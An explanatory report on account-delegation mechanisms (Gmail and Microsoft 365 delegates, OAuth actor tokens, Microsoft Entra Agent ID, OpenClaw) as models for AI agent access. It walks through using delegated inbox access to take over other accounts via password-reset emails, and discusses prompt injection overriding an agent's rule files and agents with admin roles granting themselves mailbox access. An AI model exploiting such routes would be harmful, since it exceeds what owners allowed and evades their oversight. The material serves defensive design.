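# Human account-delegation features as models for AI agent access

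## Sharing a password, naming a delegate and authorizing an app

Account delegation means letting someone else act in an account on the owner's behalf. For example, assistants answer their employers' mail, adult children pay a parent's bills, and caregivers file forms for people who cannot. Some services have a feature for this that lets the helper, called a delegate, act in the owner's account under a separate identity. If a service has no such feature, the owner can still share a password.

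The helper may now be an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as filling in forms or sending messages. The arrangements that services built for human helpers are the obvious models for giving an agent access. These arrangements differ a good deal, as an ordinary email account illustrates.

### One inbox, three ways in

The quickest way for an account owner to let an assistant answer their email is to share the password. A password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a service (other examples are passkeys, card numbers and digital tokens). The mail service treats anyone who enters the password as the owner, so it can't distinguish the assistant from the owner. The owner also can't limit what the assistant does with the account. The assistant can read every message, delete the archive and, unless the service asks for further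 proof of identity, change the password. Google tells owners never to give their password to an outside app, because the app would then have full access to the account.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists other problems with letting an app hold the password. The app has to store it, usually in plain text, so a break-in at the app exposes everything the password protects. The owner also cannot set an end date for the app's access, or revoke it without revoking every other app's access too.

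Revocation means ending a grant of access before it would end by itself. With a shared password, the owner can do this only by changing the password. According to Google, a change signs the account out everywhere except on devices the owner uses to confirm a login, some devices with authorized apps, and some home devices. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that it also cancels the permissions of mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, which stop syncing until the owner signs in again. So an owner who wants to remove one assistant interrupts other helpers too. The same page exempts programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, from this cancellation, including those that read mail, so a script that the assistant set up while holding the password could presumably go on running.

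Gmail also lets the owner name the assistant as a delegate. The assistant signs in to a separate account and opens the owner's inbox from there, so the service can distinguish the assistant's actions from the owner's. According to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, a delegate can read, send and delete mail but cannot change the password. The owner can end the arrangement by deleting one entry in the settings, without changing any password. The weakness is that Google sets the scope, meaning the set of data and actions that a grant of access covers. The steps for adding a delegate don't let the owner choose what that delegate may do.

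If the assistant is software, the owner can authorize it as an app. The service then gives the app a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission, and the usual protocol for this is OAuth. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site:

1. The printing service sends the owner to a login page that the photo site trusts.
2. The owner signs in there and approves the request, so the printing service never learns the password.
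3. The login server issues the printing service an access token with a particular scope and lifetime.
4. The printing service presents the token whenever it fetches a photo, and the photo site checks it each time.

Access tokens can be short-lived. If the app needs longer access, the server may also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens as the old ones expire.

Google defines several scopes for email. One lets an app view messages and settings, and another lets it only send mail. "Compose" lets it manage drafts and send mail. "Modify" lets it read, compose and send mail, but only the widest scope also lets it bypass the trash and delete messages permanently. An app that answers mail has to read and send, so it would request either the first two scopes or "modify".

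An owner can limit an app's access only by the scopes the service has defined. No scope lets an app save drafts in the mailbox without also letting it send them, and none restricts an app to certain correspondents or dates. An owner who wants to approve each reply must either trust the app to wait for approval or grant read-only access and paste the suggested text in by hand.

An app's access is much easier to revoke than a shared password. Google shows each linked app on its own page, along with the access it has, and the owner can remove one app without affecting the others. Some grants have an optional time limit. After removal, the developer still has any data the app already copied, and the owner may have to ask the developer to delete it.

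An authorized app has its own identity, so the service can list the app and revoke its access. The contents of the app's token determine whether each system it reaches can tell the app from the owner.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. It describes how a program trades one token for another. When A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context". With delegation, A "still has its own identity separate from B", and it is clear to everyone that A acts as B's representative. For accounts, this means the service sees only the owner under impersonation, but sees both the owner and whoever is acting for the owner under delegation.

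By that test, sharing a password is impersonation, and Gmail's delegate feature is delegation. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonating token can still be limited to a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. People often confuse how much a helper may do with whether the service can tell the helper apart from the account owner. A shared password handles both badly, while an impersonating token can limit what the helper does but still leave the service unable to tell who is acting.

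In RFC 8693 the difference comes down to one field. A program that wants delegation sends the authorization server two tokens, one for the person it acts for and one for the party that will act. With only the owner's token, delegation is impossible. With both, the server may return a single token that identifies the two parties. For the email task, its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "owner@example.com",
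  "act": { "sub": "assistant@example.com" },
  "scope": "read send",
  "exp": 1796432400
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, holds the owner. The "act" field, for actor, holds the assistant. "Scope" lists the permissions, and "exp" is the moment of expiry, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. Delete the "act" line and what remains is an impersonation token, with the same owner, permissions and expiry and no trace of the assistant. (A real token would also name its issuer and the service it is meant for, and the issuer would typically sign it so that nobody can quietly alter a line.)

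Actor fields can nest. If the assistant passes the job to another program, which obtains a new token, that program becomes the current actor and the assistant's entry is nested inside the program's. The service must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are included as history. A token can also have a "may act" field, which identifies in advance who is eligible to act for the owner.

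Naming the actor separately from the owner is useful to a service even when the scope is the same. The service can record who did what, and it can write rules about the actor. Haldar, in an essay on logins for AI agents, suggests that a service could refuse a password reset or an account deletion whenever the actor is an AI agent, while still accepting it from the owner. Under impersonation, the service can't apply such a rule because the two requests look alike.

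The actor field has limits. RFC 8693 lets each authorization server decide whether to issue a two-name token. It also does not link the new token to the old ones, so canceling the owner's original token does not generally cancel the assistant's. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, McGuinness (2026) objects that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. Engineers do use the field inside companies. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), for instance, describes a system in which the company's login service names the AI agent as the actor in the token and keeps the employee as the subject.

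### An AI agent in the owner's browser

Outside such systems, a personal AI agent faces what Haldar calls two bad options. It can use a limited token, which restricts it to the functions a service makes available to programs, or the owner's login, which gives it full access. Even OAuth does not guarantee delegation. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, warns that developers who apply OAuth to AI agents unchanged end up either replaying the user's token, which is impersonation, or issuing overly broad keys.

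An AI agent that works in the owner's logged-in browser impersonates the owner. When the owner signs in, the service gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request as proof of the login. When the AI agent clicks and types in that browser, its requests carry the owner's cookie and the name of an ordinary browser, and they come from the owner's internet address. The AI agent has no login of its own and the requests have no actor field, so the service records the AI agent's clicks as the owner's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, calls it "nearly impossible" to tell the two apart.

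A website may be able to tell an AI agent from the person whose password it uses by how it behaves, even if the contents of their requests don't distinguish them. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They then trained classifiers to tell the visitors apart. Using only the technical traits of the browser and machine, a classifier scored about 0.82 out of 1, mainly because three of the AI agents looked alike. With typing, scrolling and mouse movement, it scored above 0.99. Several AI agents pasted whole passages of text or typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

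It is uncertain how far this carries over to real services. The classifiers had trained on the same seven AI agents and three tasks they were tested on, and Wang and colleagues expect that later AI agents may move more like people. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection, which they tried for comparison, caught one of the seven agents.

An AI agent that signs in as the account owner is still impersonating the owner, even if the service detects it every time. By detecting the agent, the service learns that software is using the account, and perhaps which product it is, but not whether the owner asked for the software or what the owner allowed it to do. To learn that, the service needs a record of the owner's permission in a form it can check.

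### Seven questions for any arrangement

Payment cards, powers of attorney, government accounts and patient portals give helpers access in different ways and use different terms for it. We can compare them with the inbox and with one another by asking the same seven questions about each.

1. Whom does the service identify? It may see the owner alone, or the owner and the helper. With an AI agent there is a further wrinkle, since the record might name the software, the company that runs it, or both.

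2. What is the scope, and who draws it? For apps that read Gmail, Google writes the menu, the developer asks for items on it, and the owner approves or declines.

3. What does the arrangement always exclude? Some acts stay with the owner however much the owner trusts the helper. Changing the password is one that a Gmail delegate can never perform.

4. What does the service log, and who can read the log? An audit log is a record of who did what in an account and when. A two-name token gives a service the means to keep an accurate one, but RFC 8693 does not oblige the service to keep it, or to show it to the owner.

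5. How does access end? The owner may end it, or an expiry date may. It also matters whether removing one helper disturbs the others, and what the helper keeps afterward.

6. Who pays for a mistake? If the assistant is taken in by a false invoice and tells a colleague to pay it, nothing in the password, the delegate setting or the token decides who bears the loss. Law and contracts decide that, and they treat different kinds of account differently.

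7. Who may refuse the arrangement? A helper can decline, and a Gmail invitation lapses after a week if the invited person does nothing. An employer can switch delegation off for its staff. The service may have a veto as well: Google makes developers pass a verification before their apps can have wide access to people's mail, and those that store or transmit such data on servers must also go through a security assessment.

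## Email and calendar delegates in Gmail and Microsoft 365

Gmail and Microsoft 365 both let an account owner name a delegate. Gmail gives every delegate the same level of access, which covers all the mail, while Microsoft 365 lets the owner choose a level for each folder and has separate permissions for reading and sending mail.

### One level of access in Gmail

To add a delegate, the owner confirms their identity to Google, opens the Gmail settings on a computer and enters the delegate's address. Once the delegate accepts the invitation, access can take up to 24 hours to start. Delegates could open the owner's inbox only on the web until mid-2026, when Google announced delegate access for the phone apps in *Work with delegated Gmail accounts from mobile devices* (2026).

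Google's developer guide *Manage delegates* explains that an organization's own program can add a delegate to an employee's Gmail account, and that Gmail then marks the delegate as accepted without sending a verification email. An employee may therefore have a delegate they never chose. Google tells owners of work accounts who find an unfamiliar delegate to ask their administrator about it.

A Gmail delegate can read, send and delete mail, and view and add contacts. A delegate can't chat as the owner or change the password or any other Google Account settings. Google also withholds features that connect the mailbox to its other services, such as saving an attachment to Drive, adding an email to Tasks, starting a video meeting or using Gemini, Google's AI assistant, on the grounds that the owner has granted permission only to manage email.

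Delegates can't appoint further delegates. Mount Holyoke College notes in its instructions for staff and students that the settings page for managing delegates opens only for someone who signs in with the owner's username and password.

Gmail sets no such limits inside the mailbox, so an owner can't let a delegate read mail without also letting them send it. Bardavid (2018) states this in *Gmail Delegation*, a guide her company updated in November 2026, and advises putting sensitive work on a separate address. The company sells a competing shared inbox, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but Google's setup steps support her claim.

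Personal Gmail accounts can have up to 10 delegates and work or school accounts up to 1,000, of whom about 40 can use the mailbox at once. Google warns that programs that access the mailbox frequently may reduce how many delegates can use it at once. The developer guide gives a limit of 25 delegates for work accounts, but this is probably out of date, since Google repeated the limit of 1,000 in its 2026 announcement.

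Owners of Gmail work accounts can add only people or groups in their own organization as delegates. They can't add an outside assistant who has a personal Gmail address, and they can add an AI agent only if the organization gives it its own account. Google states no such rule for personal accounts.

Software from other companies may not work with delegation at all. Superhuman's *Executive Assistants Working in Gmail via Delegation* explains that assistants can't use their delegate access to sign in to Superhuman Mail, an email app that uses AI to sort messages and draft replies. They can keep working in Gmail, or the executive can give them login information for Superhuman Mail. An assistant who uses that login is impersonating the executive again, even though Gmail already lists them as a delegate.

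### Folder roles and calendars in Microsoft 365

Microsoft offers delegate access only on work and school accounts, according to Microsoft's *About delegates*. The owner picks a role for each of five parts of the mailbox: inbox, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. A Reviewer can read items. An Author can also create items and change or delete the ones they created. An Editor can also change or delete the owner's items.

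The owner can also choose "None". According to Microsoft, if all five are set to None, the delegate can only send messages on the owner's behalf. Gmail has no equivalent of this send-only access, or of a Reviewer who can read the inbox but not delete anything from it. Setup is awkward, though, because owners who use the new version of Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, have to switch to the classic version to assign roles for mail folders.

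Administrators of Exchange Online, the mail server behind Microsoft 365, have a second set of controls beyond those that owners see, and these apply to the whole mailbox. The main one, Full Access, lets a delegate open the mailbox and view, add or remove anything in it, but not send mail from it. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* lists two separate permissions for sending, neither of which lets the delegate read the mailbox. An administrator can therefore let one person sort mail and another send it.

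Calendars have their own levels. The owner can let someone see only when they are busy, or also the titles and locations of events, or all the details. People outside the organization can have no more than that. Colleagues can become editors, who change the calendar, or delegates, who also receive and answer meeting requests for the owner. Microsoft lets the owner decide where those requests go:

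- to the delegate only;
- to the delegate, with a copy to the owner for information;
- to both, so that either can respond.

The choice applies to all of the owner's calendar delegates. If a delegate accepts a meeting, it appears on the owner's calendar with a note that the delegate accepted it.

An owner can also mark individual events as private. Delegates then see the time of the event but not its subject, location or other details, unless the owner ticks a box that lets a particular delegate view private events. This lets the owner share a whole calendar and still hide the details of a medical appointment.

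Marking an item as private in Outlook may not securely hide it from delegates. Microsoft's *Options for sharing and delegating folders in Outlook for Mac* warns that delegates could view private events, contacts or messages "by using other software applications", and advises owners to keep private items in a separate, unshared folder. The warning suggests that, at least in some setups, Outlook hides the details on the screen but the server still sends them. An AI agent that fetched the calendar directly from the server might then receive details that a human delegate using Outlook would not see.

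### Send As and Send on Behalf

Microsoft's two sending permissions differ in what the recipient sees. Under Send on Behalf, the message shows both names, as "assistant on behalf of owner", and replies go to the owner's mailbox. Under Send As, the message shows only the owner as the sender.

Send on Behalf and Send As produce different message data. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* gives the example of Adele Vance, who has permission to send for Pradeep Gupta. Each message has a "from" field for the person it appears to come from and a "sender" field for the person who sent it. Under Send on Behalf, "from" contains Gupta and "sender" contains Vance. Under Send As, both fields have the same value. The sending program fills in only "from", and Microsoft's server sets "sender" according to Vance's permissions, so she can't hide her name by leaving it out.

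In Microsoft 365, mailbox owners can grant Send on Behalf themselves, but only an administrator can grant Send As. If an assistant has both permissions, Exchange always uses Send As, so the assistant can't choose to have the email show recipients who is writing.

Gmail offers a similar choice as a display setting. By default, messages from a delegate show the delegate's address. Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account* explains that a workplace administrator can instead make messages show only the owner, and can let employees choose.

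The same arrangement can therefore be delegation from the email service's perspective and effectively impersonation from the recipient's. With Send As, Microsoft records the assistant as the sender, but the client who receives the message sees only the executive's name. An organization that lets an AI agent send mail would likewise have to decide whether recipients can see that the agent sent it. Giving the agent its own technical identity would not settle this.

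The owner may also not have a copy of what the delegate wrote. When a program signed in as the delegate sends a message for the owner, Microsoft saves it in the delegate's Sent Items folder by default. An administrator can change this so that the owner's folder always gets a copy.

### What the logs record

Microsoft keeps an audit log for each mailbox and turns it on by default in every organization. Microsoft sorts the entries into three sign-in types, according to how the person reached the mailbox:

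- Owner, for the account that the mailbox belongs to.
- Delegate, for anyone using Full Access, Send As or Send on Behalf. This includes an administrator who has Full Access to someone's mailbox.
- Admin, for legal and compliance searches, for a low-level mailbox editing tool, and for an account that impersonates the user under a special role. Microsoft mentions applications as holders of that role.

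If someone signed in with the owner's password, Exchange would log them as the owner. When a program uses the special role to impersonate the owner, Exchange logs it as an admin, which at least separates the program's actions from the owner's.

For delegates, Exchange records these actions by default:

- accessing mail;
- sending a message as the owner or on the owner's behalf;
- creating items such as drafts, contacts and calendar events (but not folders);
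- changing a message, moving it to Deleted Items, deleting it from there or purging it for good;
- changing who has permission to use a folder;
- adding or changing inbox rules, which can move or delete messages as they arrive;
- labeling an item as an official record.

Opening a folder, opening an attachment and moving a message to an ordinary folder aren't on the default list, though an administrator can add them. If an administrator turns on folder records for delegates, Exchange merges them into one record per folder in 24 hours. An assistant who opens the inbox at nine in the morning and again at five leaves a single entry, which shows that the assistant used the folder that day but not how often.

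The record of mail access also has gaps. According to Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 mail access records in less than 24 hours, Exchange stops creating them for the next 24 hours but keeps recording other actions, such as deletions. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reach this limit. A human assistant would seldom read that much mail in a day, but an AI agent working through years of old mail might, and Exchange would then stop logging what the agent read while it was most active.

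A mail program can download a whole folder, and its user can then read the messages offline. Microsoft acknowledges that its auditing can't capture this offline reading, so an investigator can see that someone downloaded the folder but not which messages they read afterward.

Exchange keeps mailbox audit records for 90 days by default. An administrator can set a longer period, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't make events older than 90 days searchable in the audit log. That limit is inconsistent with other Microsoft pages, which give 180 days for the organization-wide log in the standard auditing product and one year for Exchange records in the premium one. An organization that might need to examine a delegate's conduct months later should check which period applies.

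The owner can't read these records directly. Exchange stores them in a hidden folder in the owner's mailbox, but nobody can open them there, and administrators have to search them. An executive who wants to know whether an assistant read a certain message therefore has to ask the IT department. An administrator can also turn off mailbox logging for a particular user, including for what that user does as a delegate in other people's mailboxes.

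Gmail has comparable records for workplaces. Google's *View more information on email delegate activity in the Security Investigation Tool* (2022) announced log entries showing whether a delegate had opened or replied to a message, moved it to the trash, clicked a link or downloaded an attachment. At first, only customers on certain enterprise and education plans could see these entries. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that more administrators would have access to the Gmail log.

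According to Google's *Gmail log events*, the log now records the delegate's email address in one field and, in another labeled "By an agent", whether an automated agent or workflow took the action. The log can therefore distinguish the owner, a human delegate and some kinds of software, although the agent details described in the document are for flows built in Google's Workspace Studio. Google keeps these records for six months, and administrators can't delete them or change that period, which protects against tampering better than Microsoft's settings do.

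Here too, the log is available to the administrator, not the account owner. A personal Gmail account has no administrator. Someone who adds a relative as a delegate can see the relative's address on messages the relative sends, but has no comparable log of what the relative opened or deleted.

### Removing a delegate

A delegate signs in with their own password, so changes to the owner's password may not affect them. Google says a delegate can still access the account after the owner's password expires. To prevent this, it advises the owner to reset the password or remove the delegate.

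Removing the delegate looks safer than resetting the owner's password, because Google doesn't explain whether a delegate regains access after a reset. Another entry on the same page suggests that this could happen. If an administrator requires the owner to change the password at the next sign-in, delegates lose access only until the owner changes it.

Google doesn't say how soon removing a delegate takes effect, or whether a delegate who already has the inbox open loses access at once. The closest evidence concerns signing a user out of a whole account. In the discussion thread *GAM signout command not working as expected* (2022), an administrator reported that a departed employee could still read and send mail from a phone after the organization had run its sign-out script. Jay Lee replied, quoting Google's guidance that ending current Gmail sessions can take up to an hour. Removing a delegate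 may take more or less time, so an owner who does so because of suspected misuse shouldn't assume that the delegate's open session has ended.

Switching delegation off for a whole organization is weaker still. Google deactivates existing delegate relationships without deleting them, and they all become active again immediately if an administrator switches the feature back on. An assistant who changed jobs within the organization in the meantime could see the old inbox in their account menu again.

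In Microsoft 365, an administrator has to remove each permission separately. Removing Full Access stops a delegate from opening the mailbox, but Send As permission on the same mailbox has its own removal command. Even deleting the delegate's account may leave permission entries behind. ArjanBroekhuizen (2025), in *Discrepancy with shared mailbox when removing user-mailbox*, described finding such entries on a company's shared mailboxes. Another forum member replied that Exchange clears Full Access automatically, but administrators have to delete the old Send As entries by hand.

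Mail that the delegate's computer has already downloaded is harder to take back. Microsoft describes a fault in Exchange Server 2016 and 2019, since fixed, in which former delegates still saw a shared mailbox in Outlook after losing permission. They couldn't do anything in it, but if they had earlier chosen to download shared folders, they could still see all the messages from the time when they had access. The fault kept the mailbox visible, but the messages were still readable because the delegate's computer had its own copy, which changing a permission on the server doesn't by itself erase.

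### How mailbox access opens other accounts

Many websites treat control of an email address as proof of identity. If a customer forgets a password, the site emails a link for choosing a new one. A delegate who can read all of the owner's mail can read that message too. Suppose an executive uses one Gmail address both for work and for an online shop, and has made an assistant a delegate:

1. The assistant goes to the shop's login page, enters the executive's address and clicks "Forgot password".
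2. The shop emails a reset link to that address.
3. The assistant opens the message in the delegated inbox and follows the link.
4. The assistant chooses a new password, signs in to the shop and deletes the message.

Gmail identified the assistant correctly throughout, but the shop checked only that the link was valid. Delegated access to the executive's mail has therefore let the assistant impersonate the executive at the shop and do anything the executive can do there, such as order with a saved card. This is even easier at services that email a one-time code or link for each sign-in. The assistant doesn't have to change a password, so the executive is never locked out and has less reason to notice.

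Whether a delegate can do this depends on the level of access. The table assumes that the reset message arrives in the main inbox.

| Access | Can read the reset message | Can delete it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail delegate | Yes | Yes |
| Outlook, inbox set to None | No | No |
| Outlook, inbox Reviewer or Author | Yes | No |
| Outlook, inbox Editor | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange, Full Access | Yes | Yes |
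| Exchange, Send As or Send on Behalf alone | No | No |

None of Gmail's delegate settings prevents a delegate from using a password reset email to get into the executive's shop account. Delegates can't change the executive's Google Account password, but that rule doesn't protect the shop account. Filing reset messages under a label wouldn't help either, because the delegate has access to the whole mailbox.

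Read-only access doesn't prevent this trick either, because the delegate only needs to read the message. In Outlook, a Reviewer can follow the link just as an Editor can, but can't delete the message, so the executive might notice it. An app or AI agent with Gmail's read-only scope could likewise find and use a reset link, even though it couldn't send or delete anything.

Outlook lets an owner set inbox access to None for an assistant who only manages the calendar. This may take little effort because, according to staff guidance from Drexel LeBow, Drexel University's business school, a new delegate can by default read meeting requests and responses but no other messages in the inbox.

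If an assistant does need the inbox, the owner could write a rule that moves password-reset and sign-in messages to a folder the assistant can't open, in line with Microsoft's advice about private items. The rule would have to recognize these messages from every service the owner uses, and any it missed would land in the shared inbox. It also wouldn't work against a delegate with Full Access, who can open every folder.

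The logs could help an organization find out afterward. When a user clicks a link in a message, Google records the link's web address and the delegate's email address, so an administrator could see that the assistant had followed the shop's reset link. But administrators can search only for data in messages that haven't been deleted from the trash, so a delegate who permanently deleted the message might prevent them from finding that evidence. Microsoft's mailbox log would show by default that the delegate accessed mail and deleted a message, but it doesn't record link clicks.

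Protections outside the mailbox are more dependable. The owner can register important accounts under a second email address that has no delegates. A service can also require something that doesn't arrive by email to reset a password, such as a passkey or a code from an app on the owner's phone.

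## AI agents with their own workplace accounts

An organization that wants an AI agent to handle mail as a human assistant does must first decide whose account the agent will use. Microsoft now offers user accounts made for AI agents in Entra, the directory where organizations that use Microsoft 365 manage their employees' accounts and logins. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra for AI agents, reached full release in April 2026, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release note.

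### A user account with a parent

Entra first gives an AI agent an "agent identity", the kind of directory entry it uses for software. *Entra Agent Users*, a set of notes from a Microsoft project, says that software entries can't have a mailbox, join a Teams chat as a participant or appear in the organization chart. An organization that needs these features can add a second entry for the agent, a user account. With the right licenses, this account gets its own mailbox, calendar and file storage, and colleagues can mention it by name in Teams and in documents, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*.

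Each user account belongs to one agent identity, its parent, which can have no other user account. Nobody can move the account to a different parent. If an administrator deletes the parent, Entra deletes the account too, so it can't remain after the agent is gone, as a departed employee's account sometimes does.

The account has no password or passkey. Microsoft allows it only one credential, a reference to its parent, and the AI agent signs in through a chain of tokens:

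1. The "blueprint", a template from which the organization creates agent identities, proves itself to Entra and receives a token meant for one particular agent identity.
2. The agent identity uses that token to get one of its own.
3. The agent identity presents both tokens and receives a third, which lets it act as the user account.

No human takes part in these steps. Microsoft calls the last one impersonation, though the agent identity is impersonating an account that exists only for the AI agent.

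Employees therefore have no password to share or to type into a fake login page. But the blueprint still has a credential. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that whoever controls a blueprint controls all its agent identities, and that it can have up to 250 of them in each organization's directory, each with its own user account. A software company can also publish a blueprint for its customers to use. Someone who added a credential to that blueprint at the software company could then sign in as AI agents in the customers' directories. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers used a compromised app in one organization's directory to gain powers in another's.

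These user accounts have been slower to mature than the rest of Agent ID. In June 2026, Datadog found that administrators still couldn't create one in Entra's admin pages and had to send a request to a test version of Microsoft's programming interface.

### Powers that Microsoft withholds

Microsoft designed many Entra functions on the assumption that a careful human administrator would use them. It worries that an AI agent with the same powers could quickly delete users or change security settings on a large scale. AI agents therefore can't hold certain administrator roles in Entra, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole directory, and User Administrator. They also can't hold custom roles or join groups that confer administrator roles.

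Microsoft also blocks AI agents from getting some of the permissions that programs can normally request, and administrators can't override these blocks. An agent can't get permission to manage all applications, role assignments or user accounts, or to use the directory with the full access of the signed-in user.

Microsoft says AI agents can have only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but its list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Billing Administrator. Exchange administrators can give people Full Access to mailboxes, so an AI agent with that role could presumably give itself access to everyone's mail. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker who took over an AI agent with one of these roles could do serious damage. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of temporary privileges for AI agents, which would at least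 shorten the time in which an agent could do harm with such a role.

An AI agent can also get access that nobody meant to give it. Many organizations give licenses, apps or shared files to groups that Entra fills automatically, using a rule such as "all users who are members rather than guests". *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which an administrator created a user account for an AI agent in a demonstration directory and found that it matched that rule within minutes. In a working organization, the agent would have received any licenses, apps or files assigned to the group.

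Administrators can fix this by adding a condition that excludes any account created from a blueprint. The condition is easy to get wrong. One version that other administrators had suggested matched neither the AI agent nor the human test user, so it would have emptied the group. The wider problem is that administrators wrote their rules when every member account belonged to a person.

### Owners, sponsors and managers

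Entra lets an organization assign three kinds of people to an AI agent. One is an "owner", the technical administrator of the agent's identity. The word has a different meaning when applied to a mailbox.

| Role | Required | Who can hold it | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | People or programs | Change settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, disable, delete and restore the identity |
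| Sponsor | Yes | People or groups | Request access for the AI agent, disable or delete its identity, change its sponsors |
| Manager | No | One person | Request access for the AI agent's user account and see it listed as a direct report |

The sponsor is accountable for the AI agent's purpose and decides whether the organization still needs it. According to Microsoft, nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor. If an employee creates one through an app and doesn't name a sponsor, Entra normally assigns that employee. Sponsors can't change the technical settings, and an owner can restore anything a sponsor deletes. Microsoft contradicts itself on whether a sponsor who has disabled an AI agent can enable it again.

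This requirement applies to the agent identity, not to its user account. The account can have a separate sponsor, but that person can only request access for it and take part in approvals. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft added an explanation in July that it intended account sponsors mainly for outside guests. Microsoft recommends treating the agent identity's sponsor as the responsible person. If an organization's emergency plan lists only the account's sponsor, that person might be unable to stop the AI agent.

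Microsoft provides automatic workflows for when a sponsor leaves the organization. They notify the sponsor's manager and transfer the role, so that the AI agent doesn't keep working with nobody responsible for it. A group can also be the sponsor, and every member then has a sponsor's powers. This makes the AI agent less likely to be abandoned, but it also makes it less clear who should be watching it.

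### Using an employee's permissions instead

In Microsoft's "on behalf of" flow, the AI agent works in the account of an employee who has signed in, so it doesn't need its own mailbox. Despite the similar name, this flow is separate from Exchange's Send on Behalf permission, which puts two names on a message.

The employee signs in to an ordinary app, such as a chat window, and agrees to let the AI agent act on their behalf. The app passes the employee's token to the AI agent, which exchanges it for a token that works with another service, such as mail. According to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), Microsoft clarified in August that an AI agent can't open the consent screen itself and that administrators must authorize the permissions in advance.

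When an AI agent acts on behalf of an employee, it can do only what both its own permissions and the employee's allow. In Microsoft's example, an AI agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only Alice's calendar. An AI agent with its own account has whatever access the organization has given that account, and it can keep working when no employee is signed in.

The two arrangements leave different traces in the logs. Graeber staged both in May 2026 for the security company Red Canary and published the records in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

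Using the "on behalf of" flow, Graeber had an AI agent send an email titled "Here is your invoice" from his mailbox to an outside address. Exchange's record listed Graeber as the user and the AI agent's ID in a separate field, so it met the definition of delegation. But it also listed the same ID for the signed-in user and the mailbox owner. Exchange labels a human assistant's actions as a delegate's, whereas it logged the AI agent's email as the owner's own action, with an extra field attached. The request also turned off saving a copy to Sent Items, so the owner wouldn't have found the message there. The recipient would presumably have seen only Graeber's name.

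In the other test, an AI agent used its own account to post a suspicious link in Teams. Colleagues could see a label that marked the sender as an agent, but the Teams log listed the account like any employee's. Graeber had to match the log entry to a separate sign-in log to find out that the sender was an agent and which identity was behind it.

In that sign-in log, one field shows that an AI agent signed in, and another shows whether it was acting as its own user account or as a human. Graeber notes that investigators have to infer which of the two arrangements is in use because Microsoft doesn't label it outright. They may also miss these sign-ins. Microsoft warns in *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* that an organization's existing alerts don't recognize the new values until someone updates them.

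An AI agent is easier to stop when it has its own account. Graeber gives a single command that disables the account without affecting any human's login. For AI agents that run on employees' computers, Microsoft (2026) announced controls in November that let a security team restrict the agent while the employee keeps working.

### OpenClaw's executive assistant

OpenClaw is a program for running a personal AI agent, which its user can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By default, the agent uses its owner's credentials, and its replies appear to come from the owner. OpenClaw's guide *Delegate architecture* describes a separate mode for organizations, modeled on an executive assistant. In this mode, the agent has its own email address and calendar, and sends mail on behalf of one or more people. The guide divides the agent's work into three tiers and advises starting with the lowest.

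- **Read and draft.** The AI agent reads mail, calendars and files and writes suggested replies. It has no permission to write to the mailbox, so its drafts go to a chat where a human can act on them.
- **Send on behalf.** It sends email and creates calendar events under its own identity, and recipients see its name "on behalf of" the other person's.
- **Act on a schedule.** It follows standing instructions at set times, for example to sort the inbox or publish posts from an approved queue. Humans review the results afterward.

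For the second tier, an administrator runs one existing Exchange command to give the AI agent's account the same Send on Behalf permission that a human assistant would get. However, OpenClaw's instructions call for an ordinary user account rather than one created through Agent ID. Entra would therefore not mark the account as an AI agent's, and Microsoft's special limits on AI agents wouldn't apply to it.

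OpenClaw also tells organizations to set "hard blocks" before connecting any account. The AI agent must never email outsiders without a human's approval, export contact lists or financial records, follow commands in incoming messages, or change passwords and permissions. These blocks are sentences in files that the AI model reads at the start of each session. The rule against following commands in messages is meant to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in a message passes for an instruction from the user. However, a model fooled by an attacker may ignore all of these rules.

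OpenClaw therefore adds a layer outside the model that blocks forbidden tools even if the model tries to call them. Its sample settings forbid the tools for editing files and using a browser but allow the one that runs commands on the computer, which could probably do much of the same work. The isolated environment that the guide suggests for high-security deployments therefore seems worthwhile for others too.

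The mail server can enforce some of these rules more firmly. In *How to Set Up an Exchange Online Mailbox for OpenClaw*, Bellavance (2026) gave the AI agent its own mailbox, had it sign in with a certificate instead of a password, and used Exchange rules to control its outgoing mail. Exchange applies such rules to a message regardless of what persuaded the agent to send it.

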